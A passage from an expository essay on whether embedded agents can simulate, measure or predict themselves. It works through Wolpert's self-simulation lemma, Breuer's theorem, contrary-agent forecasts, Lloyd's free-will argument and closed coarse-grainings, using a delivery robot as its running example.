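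4. Now try to make the computer simulate its own universe up to some time Δ*t*. One of the facts that it needs is its own starting state, *n*. But its starting state is the program it is about to run, and that program has to include *n*. In Wolpert's notation, *n* = N̂(*k*, ⟨Δ*t*, *w*, *n*⟩), where *k* is a program that computes *g*, and N̂ is the recipe that turns a program and its data into a starting state for the computer.
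5. Apply the recursion theorem, with *g* in the place of Q. It guarantees a program *n*\* for which run(*n*\*, *w*₀) = *g*(Δ*t*, *w*₀, *n*\*).
6. Start the computer with *n*\*. By the assumption in step 3, its memory will eventually hold run(*n*\*, *w*₀). By step 5, this is the state that the surroundings and the computer reach at Δ*t* when the computer starts with *n*\*, which it did.

The formula in step 4 is a *fixed-point equation*, because *n* must be something the recipe turns back into itself. Royce's map has a fixed point too, since the nested maps shrink towards a single spot that lies exactly on the place it represents. For the computer, the recursion theorem guarantees that the equation has a solution.

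The same *n*\* works for every starting state of the surroundings, though a different Δ*t* will usually need a different program. The lemma proves that a suitable program exists, and Wolpert also shows that an algorithm can produce *n*\* from *g* and Δ*t*.

In his example, a laptop's owner loads the right program, feeds in the current state of everything outside the laptop (including the owner), isolates the machine and starts it. After some finite time it stops, and its memory contains the state that the laptop and the rest of the universe were in at Δ*t*.

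This differs from giving a computer its own description to run. Wolpert points out that a universal machine given a description of itself and some input does what it would have done with that input. To make it simulate its actual run this way, one would have to write an infinitely long string in which each description contains the next. The recursion theorem avoids that regress.

### Why the answer comes late

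The computer always finishes after the moment it describes, and Wolpert proves this by a simple comparison of lengths. Suppose that the laptop has finished by noon and its memory holds the complete state of the universe at noon. That state includes the contents of the laptop's memory at noon. So the memory holds a copy of its entire contents and also a record of the surroundings, which makes it longer than itself. (The proof needs a way of encoding pairs in which the pair is always longer than its second member.)

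The delay also means the laptop never has to complete an infinite series of simulations within simulations. At noon the real laptop is still in the middle of its calculation, so the simulated laptop at noon is too. The simulation therefore only has to contain an unfinished calculation, not a completed copy of itself.

Wolpert describes a program that helps explain this. The computer receives the starting state of its surroundings, cuts itself off from them, and only counts steps until Δ*t*. Its own state at Δ*t* is easy to write down because it consists of the original data, a counter that has reached Δ*t*, and a few internal settings. Afterwards, the computer makes a second copy of the original data and uses it to calculate the state of the surroundings at Δ*t*. When it finishes, its memory holds a description of the complete state of the universe at Δ*t*, including the computer's own state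 at that time.

He concedes that this looks like a mild form of cheating. In a worse form, a blank computer waits until Δ*t* and records what its surroundings are doing, but isolating the computer soon after the start prevents this. Another version of the lazy program does more work, calculating one complete state of the universe after another, but it finishes describing each moment only when the next moment on its list arrives.

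The delay makes the lemma useless to the robot's customer. Wolpert proves that the running time always exceeds Δ*t*, and so has no upper limit as Δ*t* grows, though a later moment may take less time to work out than an earlier one. He leaves open how many times longer than Δ*t* the fastest program would take, how this depends on the size of the surroundings, and how hard it is to find *n*\*. He also suggests, for convenience, giving the computer an instruction that copies any amount of data in a single step, which no real machine has.

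Calude and colleagues reach a related limit by a different argument. They show that a universal computer cannot reproduce the result of every computation, including its own, in less time than the original took. If it could, it could take the fastest program by which it can get some result and get the same result with a faster one, which is impossible. This argument applies to the computer's own most efficient computations, so it leaves room for shortcuts wherever a machine works inefficiently, as most machines do.

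### Unlimited memory and a supplied world

The lemma also assumes that the computer's memory can grow by any finite amount, as many times as necessary, while the surroundings have a fixed, finite number of states. An agent is usually in the opposite position, as a small part of a large world. The computer's final output has to include the state of the surroundings, so unless that state compresses well, the memory has to be large enough to record everything outside the computer. For a robot, this includes its own wheels and motors.

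The assumption is much easier to meet if the "universe" is small and the description coarse, and Wolpert allows both. A warehouse computer might count as one half of a universe and the arrangement of boxes on the shelves as the other half, provided that nothing else affects where the boxes go. Such a computer could probably satisfy a finite version of the lemma today. It would simulate itself completely at that level of description, but it would not simulate its atoms.

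In the laptop example, the owner also feeds in the starting state of the surroundings, and Wolpert doesn't need to explain how she found it out. She must also know the exact law *g*, because the program *n*\* depends on it. In Calude and colleagues' terms, the self-description is passive throughout. Quantum mechanics may make even this impossible, because its no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state. Wolpert leaves open whether this means that self-simulation could never occur at the quantum level in our universe. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself.

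The claim that a system cannot simulate itself is therefore false as a theorem of logic. It becomes true only under some further condition, such as a deadline, a fixed memory or a ban on outside help. Real agents usually face all three, so the lemma does not make exact self-simulation practical for them. Demski and Garrabrant are still right that an embedded agent has to rely on models that fit within the environment they model, but the reason is limited resources, not an infinite regress. A ban on outside help also raises the question of what a system can learn by measuring itself, on which the physicist Thomas Breuer proved a theorem. A deadline raises the question of prediction, where an earlier result of Wolpert's sets a limit that more memory would not remove.

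## Whether a system can know its own exact state or predict its own future

A robot has to measure itself to detect what has changed since it left the factory, such as its battery charge or the wear on its wheels. The instruments and memory it uses to do this are part of what it is measuring.

### Sixteen records for 1,024 states

A hypothetical robot made of ten parts, each either up or down, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Four of the parts serve as its memory, and the other six are its wheels, motor and battery. The memory has only 2⁴ = 16 patterns, so whatever code the robot uses, its records can single out at most 16 of the 1,024 states. The memory can hold the same pattern while the other six parts are in any of their 64 states.

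Enlarging the memory does not remove the problem. If nine of the ten parts are memory, there are 512 patterns, and each still matches two states of the robot. If all ten are memory, every state has its own pattern, but only because the memory is now the whole robot, with no wheels or other parts left to record.

The count assumes that all 1,024 states can occur. If the memory's state always determined the state of the other six parts, only 16 states would occur, and the memory would be enough to tell them apart. When all 1,024 can occur, the robot can't hold a record of its whole state at once, but it can still learn any single fact about its other parts. It can copy four of the six into memory, then erase them and copy the remaining two. Or it can record how many of the six are up, which has seven possible answers and fits in three memory parts.

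### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a general version of this result: no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, and it holds whether the system changes by fixed laws or partly by chance. The idea of the proof rests on three assumptions:

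1. The observer is only part of the system, and at least two different states of the whole system, *s* and *s*′, leave the observer in the same state.
2. Anything the observer has found out shows up in the observer's own state.
3. The same record always supports the same conclusion.

The observer has the same record in *s* and *s*′, so it draws the same conclusion in both and cannot tell them apart.

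The first assumption is easy to accept in the classical case. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) points out that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) describes the same situation with two maps, one from the state of the whole to the state of the observer, and an inference map that leads back. The inference map can be ambiguous because several states of the whole may correspond to the same observer state.

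Quantum mechanics adds a difficulty beyond the number of parts, because some facts about an entangled system are not contained in any of its parts. Breuer's theorem implies that an observer entangled with an outside system cannot measure the correlations between the two.

Measuring also changes what the robot measures. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, notes that an observer inside a system has to interact with the object it inspects, which alters both. Because quantum systems exchange energy in discrete amounts, nobody can make this disturbance as small as they like. The effect is negligible when the robot reads its battery gauge, but it matters when the robot tries to record every one of its atoms.

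In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts goes further than Breuer in one respect by arguing that an observer cannot reliably observe some single yes-or-no facts about itself. In his account, an observation leaves the observer in a state that indicates "yes" or "no", and that indication is also a fact about the observer. Suppose the observer tries to report whether it is indicating "no". Answering "yes" would be false because it would then be indicating "yes", and answering "no" would be false because it would then be indicating "no". A robot would rarely need to know this about itself, and a bystander could easily see the answer.

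### Adding a component that watches the rest

Adding a supervisor, a component whose only job is to monitor the others, cannot give the robot a complete account of itself. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) prove this in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*.

Fields and colleagues start from a system and its environment that interact only across a boundary. The boundary carries a limited number of bits, far fewer than either side contains. To turn those bits into a meaningful measurement, the system needs a physical standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. They call this standard, together with the machinery that applies it, a *quantum reference frame*.

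Their theorem says that a system cannot use one of its reference frames to determine how large that frame is, or everything it does with its inputs. The reason is that the machinery is larger than the data it reads. In the simplest design, a frame that reads *m* bits needs a number of two-state parts that grows as *m*² log₂ *m*. For ten bits, this formula gives about 330 parts, and a frame that reads ten bits cannot inspect 330 parts. (It could still store the number 330, which fits in nine bits, if somebody told it.)

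The part of the theorem relevant to the supervisor concerns two components of one system. The motor controller is part of the supervisor's environment. The supervisor receives the signals that cross the boundary between them, but many different mechanisms could produce the same signals. It therefore cannot work out the controller's complete behaviour, and a second supervisor placed above the first would have the same limitation. Fields and colleagues conclude that self-models are really models of something else, because one component is modelling another.

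They illustrate this with an artificial neural network that switches between training, when its connections change, and ordinary use, when they stay fixed. Adding a component that signals each change of mode would inform an outside observer, but it would not give the network or the component access to the network's overall design or the function it computes.

For classical machines, the result follows from an older theorem by the computer scientist Edward Moore that no finite series of experiments, each of limited precision, can establish what a closed box computes. A robot therefore knows its own components much as it knows any sealed machine. Having the source code does not fully solve the problem, because by Rice's theorem no general method can determine from a program's text how it will respond to every input.

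Fields and colleagues say that a system cannot test its self-model against observations. This seems too strong in the everyday sense of "test". If the robot's self-model predicts that the battery will last until four o'clock and it runs out at three, the model has failed a test. But the robot can't prove the model complete, however many tests it passes. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have useful self-models, as long as these are rules of thumb learned with help from the environment.

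### Forecasts that reach the agent

A robot that knows its own state only roughly might still predict its arrival accurately. The best-known argument against self-prediction would apply even to a robot that knew everything.

In the *contrary-agent argument*, a robot reads a forecast of whether it will turn left or right at a junction, then does the opposite. Programming this takes only a few lines of code. No forecast shown to the robot will be correct, even if the forecaster knows the position of every atom in the robot and has unlimited computing power.

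The forecaster can still know what the robot will do. It can show the robot a card that says "left" and seal another that says "right" in an envelope. The robot will go right, as the sealed card predicts. So the argument rules out a correct forecast only when the forecast reaches the agent in time to affect the action. A robot predicting its own route can avoid this problem if one part sends the forecast to the customer without passing it to the part that chooses the route.

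The argument also requires an agent that does the opposite of the forecast it reads. If a robot always turns left, the forecast "left" is correct whether or not the robot reads it. A robot that follows whatever forecast it reads makes either "left" or "right" correct.

Agents that react more gradually often allow a correct forecast too. Suppose that the robot would arrive 20 minutes late if it had no forecast, and that it makes up one minute for every three minutes of lateness it foresees. If it reads "20 minutes late", it will hurry and arrive about 13 minutes late. A forecast of *x* minutes is correct if

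*x* = 20 − *x*/3,

which gives *x* = 15. Told that it will be 15 minutes late, the robot makes up five and arrives 15 minutes late. This is a fixed point, like the one that the recursion theorem supplies for programs. There is always at least one if the forecast and the outcome lie in the same limited range and the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can work in the same way. If a robot that reads "left with probability *p*" turns left with probability 1 − *p*, a forecast of one half is correct. But if the robot turns right whenever *p* is at least one half and left otherwise, no forecast is correct, because its probability of turning left drops from 1 to 0 when *p* reaches one half.

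### MacKay and Popper

In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay used a similar situation to argue that people's choices are open to them in a logical sense, even if their brains are fully mechanical. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of your brain and works out that you will choose tea. MacKay assumed that what you believe affects the state of your brain. The scientist calculated what you would do without hearing the forecast. If you hear it and believe it, your brain changes, and the calculation no longer describes you.

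The scientist might look for a corrected forecast that would be accurate if you believed it. But this forecast describes your brain as it would be if you believed it, so it would be inaccurate if you didn't. MacKay concluded that you would not be mistaken to reject any complete forecast of your choice, although a bystander may be right to accept one.

This argument works better for a complete description of a person's brain, which has to include the person's beliefs, than for a forecast of the choice alone. Someone with a serious nut allergy will refuse walnut cake whether or not he believes a forecast that he will refuse it. The forecast can be accurate in both cases, so he would be wrong to disbelieve it.

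The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine could predict everything about its own future, even in a world governed by classical physics. One reason he gave was that a machine's information about itself is always out of date, because taking in the information changes the machine. He compared this to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write about the first day of his life. Popper also argued, by analogy with Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths in arithmetic, that a machine cannot answer some questions about itself.

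A machine that knows how writing a record will change it can allow for the change in advance, which weakens the argument about out-of-date information. For example, the sentence "This sentence has five words" was correct about itself as soon as somebody wrote it. Popper also took his results to show that classical physics is not deterministic, but that conclusion depends on defining determinism as predictability from inside the world. A world could follow exact laws and still contain no machine able to foresee everything it will do.

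### A question about the answer

Wolpert also bases a theorem on questions that a machine cannot answer about itself. The theorem, published in 2000 in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, is that no physical computer is predictable to itself. He restates its unusually broad definitions in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II*.

Wolpert considers complete histories of the universe. A question is a function that assigns an answer to every history. The computer's input and output are features of the history, so a computer might be a laptop or something spread over the whole universe. A target is *predictable* to a computer if, for every yes-or-no question about the target, some input makes the computer's output correct in every history that contains that input. The computer doesn't have to contain the laws of physics, or even correctly represent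 which question it is answering, as long as its answer is right.

To see why a computer is not predictable to itself, write *a*(*u*) for the answer on its screen at noon in history *u*. One yes-or-no question about its output is "Will the answer on the screen at noon be 'no'?" The correct reply is always the opposite of what the screen shows, so it is NOT *a*(*u*). If some input made the computer answer correctly, then in any history with that input

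*a*(*u*) = NOT *a*(*u*),

which is impossible. The forecast does not have to travel to a contrary agent, because the forecast is itself the event in question.

An infinitely fast computer, or one more powerful than any Turing machine, would also fail, so the obstacle is not a lack of speed or memory. It does not depend on chaos or quantum effects either.

The result extends to predicting other machines. Suppose two computers can each answer questions about the other, and people can set their inputs independently. Someone asks the first what the second will answer, and asks the second for the opposite of what the first will answer. If both were correct, their answers would have to be both the same and different, so at most one can be infallible about the other. From results of this kind, Wolpert concludes that no computer can correctly predict every system outside it before the event. Computers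 also cannot be infallible about the past, and no general-purpose device for observing or controlling things can be infallible either.

The theorem applies to computers very generally, but it shows only that each one will fail on at least one question, and hardly anybody would ask the question used in the proof. A robot could fail on that question and still be right about its arrival every day for years.

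### Deciding as the fastest way to find out

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that an agent generally has no faster way to learn what it will decide than to make the decision. He wanted to explain why people feel free even if physical laws determine their decisions. He represents the agent as a program that receives a description of a problem and either outputs yes or no or runs forever without answering.

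When time is unlimited, his argument is a version of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. So no program can tell, for every decider and problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will decide.

Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders that get a limited number of steps, *T*, with silence counting as "no". Their decisions are computable, since one can run the decider for *T* steps and look. Lloyd shows that no general method can always do this within *T* steps:

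1. Number the deciders, and let *f*(*d*, *k*) be the answer that decider *d* gives to problem *k* within the time limit.
2. Suppose that some method computes *f* within the same limit.
3. Build a decider *g* that uses this method on problem *k* and gives the opposite of *f*(*k*, *k*). Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so *g* also meets the limit and has a number of its own.
4. Give *g* its own number as the problem. By step 1 its answer is *f*(*g*, *g*), but by step 3 it is NOT *f*(*g*, *g*).

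The contradiction shows that the method in step 2 does not exist. The decider *g* is a contrary agent that makes its own forecast, so nobody has to give it one.

*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) traces a related fact, that a machine cannot simulate itself within its own time limit, to a theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere. Suppose that each state of a system stands for a function that assigns an answer to every state. If every such function had a state standing for it, then any rule for changing answers would leave at least one answer unchanged, which is called a fixed point. But the rule that swaps yes and no changes both, so some yes-or-no function has no state standing for it. Counting is enough to show this for the ten-part robot, which has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of them. Lawvere's theorem also covers infinite systems, and it shows that the impossibility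 comes from the swap's lack of a fixed point.

Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proves. In a passage quoted in *Free agency and determinism* (2021), he says that a decider cannot know her decision in advance without effectively simulating the whole process, which takes at least as much effort as deciding. His proof shows that any fully general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider, but not that every decision is hard to foresee. For example, if a program counts to a million and then always answers "yes", anyone who reads its code can tell the answer without counting.

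The proof also measures time in computational steps, so a faster machine can finish first. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain runs and reports her decision before she makes it. The proof does not rule out forecasts that are usually right. Any method must sometimes be wrong or give no answer, but Lloyd grants that better methods can fail less and less often.

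### Processes without shortcuts

Lloyd's claim would be true of any decision process that is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can find its result with less work than running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram popularised this idea. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time is reducible, because the formula 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2 gives the answer at once. Wolfram's favourite contrast to this is a *cellular automaton*, a row of black and white cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. Some of these rules produce patterns so irregular that nobody has found a way to predict the row many steps later without computing the rows in between.

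A shortcut may exist even if nobody has found one. Results like the one Lloyd uses prove that some computations have no large shortcut, but those computations are usually constructed for the proof. Wolfram's proposal that irreducibility is common among complex natural processes is a conjecture, and nobody has derived it for brains or robots from the laws of physics. Not every natural process is irreducible, since astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without simulating each day.

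The large-scale behaviour of a process may be predictable even if the process is irreducible in detail. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that simpler rules can correctly predict the large-scale behaviour of some complex cellular automata without tracking individual cells. If the robot's errands are like this, it could predict that it will arrive by noon without working through every step.

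### What the customer's forecast has to avoid

The arguments about prediction rely on different conditions, and a forecast that avoids those conditions may succeed.

| Argument | Must the forecast reach the agent? | Does it depend on speed? | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary agent | Yes, before it acts | No | Sealed forecasts, and forecasts at a fixed point |
| MacKay | Yes, and belief must make a difference | No | Forecasts that are accurate whether or not the agent believes them |
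| Popper, on out-of-date information | The machine must take in data about itself | Only because the data must be current | Records that allow for their own effect, and rough records |
| Wolpert, 2000 | The forecast is the event in question | No | Computers that fail on some questions |
| Lloyd, with a time limit | No, but the agent must be able to run the forecasting method | Yes | Faster machines, special cases and methods that sometimes fail |
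| Computational irreducibility | No | Yes | Forecasts that leave out detail |

The customer's question avoids almost all of these obstacles. She is asking about the robot's arrival at her door, not about the text message that will answer her. The robot need not tell its route planner what it told her, and if it does, there is probably a fixed point. She can also tolerate a five-minute error or an occasional wrong forecast. The remaining problem is practical, which is to find a description of the robot that is simple enough to run ahead of time and accurate enough to be useful.

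### Why Wolpert's two results agree

Wolpert's theorem of 2000 does not conflict with his self-simulation lemma. In the theorem, the computer cannot correctly answer a question about the answer it is giving at that moment, whereas in the lemma it describes an earlier moment, when it was still calculating.

Suppose that a laptop's owner wants it to work out the opposite of whatever it will display when it finishes. Kleene's recursion theorem still supplies a program *e*, this time with

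run(*e*, *x*) = NOT run(*e*, *x*).

No answer satisfies this equation, so the program never finishes. This is consistent with the recursion theorem, which guarantees an output only where the right-hand side has a value. Wolpert's 2000 definition, however, requires every history to contain some output at the appointed time. A screen that is still blank at that time must therefore count as an answer, much as Lloyd counts silence as "no".

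Because of the delay, an agent that does the opposite of whatever is predicted is not a counterexample to the lemma either. The laptop works out which way the robot turned at noon only after the robot has turned, so the robot cannot use the result to turn the other way.

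## What makes a simplified self-description work

Many descriptions of the robot are simple enough for the customer's forecast but not accurate enough. For example, someone who knows only that the robot is moving can't tell whether it will still be moving in a minute. A useful description must include enough facts about the robot now to predict the same kind of facts later.

### Groupings that stay together

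Write *f*(*x*) for the group into which a coarse-graining puts the microstate *x*, and *T*(*x*) for the microstate that follows *x*. The description is *closed* if microstates in the same group always have successors in the same group:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′), then *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*T*(*x*′)).

A closed description has a rule that gives the next group of microstates from the present group, so its user never needs to know the exact microstate. If the system changes partly by chance, microstates in the same group must all have the same probability of moving into any given group.

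Suppose a system has four microstates. A1 leads to B1, A2 leads to B2, B1 leads to A2, and B2 leads to A1. Grouping them by letter gives a closed description with two states, because every A leads to a B and every B leads to an A. Grouping them by number doesn't give a closed description, because A1 leads to a state numbered 1 but B1 leads to a state numbered 2, so someone who knows only that the number is 1 can't tell what it will be next. Both groupings reduce four states to two, so the difference comes from which details they discard.

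### A program on a chip

Engineers design computers so that the program is a closed description of the hardware. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer running the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, describes how a circuit achieves this. One range of voltages counts as 0, a higher range counts as 1, and the design avoids the values in between. An inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, settles at a high voltage for any input in the low range. Small differences between inputs therefore shrink. The circuit needs time to settle, so if the inputs change too quickly, its voltage may not count as either 0 or 1.

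A robot's program also takes in readings from its sensors, so it is closed only in the sense that its present state and those readings together determine its next state. A hardware fault can make even this false. Suppose the robot stores its battery level, 60 per cent, as the bits 00111100. A particle produced by a cosmic ray hits a memory cell and flips the third bit. The stored number is now 28, and the robot turns back to recharge. If the particle had missed, the same program state and readings would have led to a different next state. To explain the difference, the robot needs a description that includes memory cells.

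Error-correcting memory repairs this kind of damage by storing extra check bits, which let the hardware detect and correct a single wrong bit in a word. In effect, the damaged word belongs to the same group as the intact one. A permanent fault may also leave a closed description. If the cell sticks at 0, the robot will read 60 as 28 every time, and the same program state will still lead to the same next state. However, the robot will no longer be following its source code, and it would need to know this if it rewrites its own code.

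### Why closure is rare and what its absence costs

Four microstates can be grouped in 15 ways, but only three of these groupings are closed for the system above. One puts all the states into a single group, which is never wrong but carries no information. Another keeps all four apart, which simplifies nothing. The third groups them by letter and is the only useful one. Ten microstates can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

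In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) proposes that closed descriptions arise from symmetries, which are ways of exchanging microstates that leave the system's rule unchanged. In the four-state system, exchanging the numbers 1 and 2 is a symmetry. It turns "A1 leads to B1" into "A2 leads to B2", which is also true, and the same holds for the other moves. Exchanging the letters is not a symmetry, because it turns "A1 leads to B1" into "B1 leads to A1", which is false.

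Rosas tested the idea on simulated Hopfield networks, which are simple neural networks that store patterns and settle into one of them. Each had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Descriptions that ignored some of these symmetries, such as one that recorded the letter but not its orientation, predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings of the same size did. A delivery robot has no such exact symmetries, since even two memory cells of the same design differ in their atoms, so its useful self-descriptions are probably closed only approximately.

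One way to measure how much information a grouping loses is by how much knowing the microstate would improve the forecast. If we group the four-state system by number, and all four states are equally likely, the present number gives no information about the next one. The microstate determines the next number, so this grouping loses one bit of information at every step, while grouping by letter loses none.

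Small errors can add up. If the robot uses its errand list to predict each next errand and is right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets 20 errands in a row right about 82 per cent of the time and 100 in a row about 37 per cent. The robot can limit this by checking its position after every delivery, which requires extra measurements, or by adding details to the list, which takes more memory and time. It can also plan so that errors shrink, for example by scheduling a ten-minute pause before noon to absorb small delays, much as an inverter absorbs small differences in voltage.

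*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues more generally that the world is intelligible only because it allows coarse-graining. If every interaction depended sensitively on the exact position of every atom, nothing smaller than the universe could predict anything. This is plausible, but it does not guarantee a closed description for any particular question. For example, an agent may find a closed description of its battery but not of the traffic.

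### Software in natural systems

Rosas and colleagues use closure to define what it would mean for a natural system to run software. They sort the system's microscopic histories by what each implies about the future of the simpler description. They then sort the simpler description's own histories in the same way. If the two sortings match, every microscopic difference that matters to the simpler description also shows up in it, and they call the description *causally closed*. They prove that this is equivalent to *informational closure*, which means that the microscopic history adds nothing to the forecast. (The word "causal" is fully justified only if the microscopic description leaves nothing out.)

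One example is a model of gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly picked molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion microstates, but the number of molecules in the left chamber has only 41 possible values. That number is a closed description because the probabilities of its next value depend only on its current value. If 30 molecules are on the left, the chance of picking one of them is 30 in 40, whichever 30 they are. A simulation of the number can therefore be exact without tracking any individual molecule.

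A simplified description can save a great deal of computation. Rosas and colleagues also discuss a model of refugees moving between camps and other places, which is used to forecast how many people will be in each place. Under certain conditions, those totals form a closed description, and the computation needed to simulate them depends mainly on the number of places, not the number of people.

Rosas and colleagues' definition is more permissive than the one used for the four-state system, because it lets a description use its own past. Grouping by number passes their test, since the last two numbers always identify the microstate. For example, two 1s in a row mean that the system is in B1. But remembering the last two numbers means tracking four cases, as many as there were microstates. Rosas and colleagues therefore also compare the computations at each level, which shows when a closed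 description is as complicated as the original or is only recording noise. They ask whether the human brain runs software in their sense, but their worked cases are mathematical models and do not settle the question.

### What coarse-graining implies about self-knowledge

Fagan derives two limits on self-knowledge from coarse-graining. He applies them to "conscious" systems, but he defines consciousness as a measure of physical efficiency, not as experience. The first limit is that a system with a finite memory cannot distinguish all its own microstates. This rests on much the same counting argument as the ten-part robot example and is equally convincing.

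Fagan's other proposition is that no such system can perfectly predict even its own large-scale future. Two microstates that share a record today may evolve differently and later produce different records. The system has access only to the shared record, so it can't determine which later record will occur.

The proof assumes that microstates in the same group eventually separate, and therefore that the description is not closed. In the four-state system, someone who knows only the letter can never tell A1 from A2 but can still predict every later letter. So not knowing the microstate does not by itself prevent self-prediction. Fagan's own account of an inverter shows how engineers stop small differences from growing.

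No real chip is perfect, so a fault will probably separate two such microstates eventually. In that weak sense, the proposition may hold for every real machine. But it doesn't include an estimate of how long the separation takes, and a robot whose memory fails once in ten years can still make a good forecast for noon tomorrow.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

A self-model helps the robot answer questions, but it is less obvious that a machine needs any model just to do its job well. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that works to keep some outcome steady. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, and Conant and Ashby measured this predictability by the outcome's entropy, which is lower when the outcome is more predictable.

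Under the good regulator theorem, as summarised in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the simplest of the best regulators must be a *homomorphic image* of the system, roughly a coarse-grained copy. Suppose a motor controller keeps a robot at walking pace uphill, downhill and on the flat. The simplest perfect controller has one power setting for each slope, so its settings correspond to the slopes. Another controller might toss a coin on each hill to choose between two equally good motors. It would keep the speed just as steady, but the slope would no longer determine which motor it used.

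The title therefore overstates the theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". The original version also assumes that the regulator has access to the exact state of the system, which a robot with ordinary sensors does not. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

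Virgo and colleagues prove a version for every good regulator, including those with limited sensors, by changing what it means to have a model:

1. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success.
2. The agent is a good regulator if some of these successful combinations form a set that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.
3. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that go with it in that set, and treats the list as what the agent believes about its environment.
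4. These beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, although the agent may forget things.

A thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees by turning the heater on at 19 and off at 25. The temperature rises one degree per step while the heater is on and falls one degree per step while it is off. When the heater is on, the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, so an observer can treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Likewise, the observer can treat "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 25.

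Even a doorstop counts as having a model. It has only one state, so the observer attributes one unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call such a model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Because the model may be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues' proof covers systems that change in discrete steps without chance, and they say that extending it to systems that involve chance is not straightforward.

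These theorems offer little support for the idea that an agent needs a self-model. Conant and Ashby's controller models the slopes, not itself. Virgo and colleagues include agents that regulate their own internal state, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, but the model they attribute to such an agent is still of its environment. The robot needs a self-model because, unlike a thermostat, it has to answer questions about its own future behavior, such as when a customer asks tonight what it will do tomorrow.

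### Alternatives to a simplified self-model

Step 3 of the argument is that an agent must model itself in a simplified form. But an agent could still model one part of itself in detail. The robot might model a worn wheel bearing closely enough to predict when it will fail. The customer would learn little from this, because the bearing does not choose the route. Even predicting the bearing's failure requires a simpler model of the rest of the robot, to supply the load and speed.

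An exact replica outside the robot would avoid the problem of size, since the robot would not have to contain it. It would be useful for experiments. For example, an engineer could drive it over a kerb to see whether a wheel comes loose. However, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state exactly, and a physical replica runs no faster than the original. It also can't be tested in traffic that hasn't happened yet. If the robot consults its replica before choosing a route, the two are no longer in the same situation, because the replica had no replica of its own to consult.

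Copying the robot's program and memory is more practical than simulating its atoms. A faster computer could run the copy ahead of the robot, given a guess about the traffic. This works only because the program, memory and inputs are enough to determine what the robot does next, without any detail about its atoms.

The robot could also write its self-model like a quine and expand parts of it on demand. To find out what it does when the battery falls below 10 per cent, it would need to expand only one branch of the program. This works badly for questions that depend on most of the program at once. If the robot tried to work out what it will conclude from its own self-model, it might keep expanding for ever, so it would need a rule for when to stop.

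At the opposite extreme, the robot could treat itself as a black box and record only which actions follow which inputs. This record might predict its arrival times well, but if a technician gave the robot a scan of its circuits, the robot couldn't use it.

A self-model can't hold every detail of the system at once, but some parts of it can be detailed. A robot can choose which details of itself to keep, and choose different ones when it needs to answer a different question.

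### Why an agent needs several linked levels

No single level of description suits every question about the robot. The errand list is enough to estimate when the robot will reach the customer, while working that out from a circuit diagram alone would take millions of operations. If the robot keeps arriving late, the errand list lets it notice that its forecasts are failing but not find out why. The cause may be the battery or, if the battery gauge is wrong, a faulty memory cell.

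Each level of description must also be linked to the one below. "Battery at 28 per cent" must correspond to particular bits in memory, or finding a damaged cell would not help explain why the robot turned back. In the neatest cases, each level is a coarse-graining of the one below. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk through a network of tightly connected communities. Tracking which community the walker is in gives a closed description, and tracking only the size of that community gives a coarser one that is also closed. Someone who needs more detail than the size can move down to the community without tracking individual points in the network.

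An agent's models of itself will usually fit together less neatly. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* compares this to having several networks of probabilities that describe the world with different accuracy. Because its processing power is limited, the agent must use the less accurate ones most of the time and decide when to switch. The models may not match exactly, so the agent must translate between them, and they may even contradict each other. Suppose the errand list assumes the battery will last until four o'clock, while a model of the battery's chemistry predicts it will fail at three. The mismatch could be a harmless approximation if the last delivery is at noon, or a sign that one of the models needs correcting.

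### Whether higher levels are real

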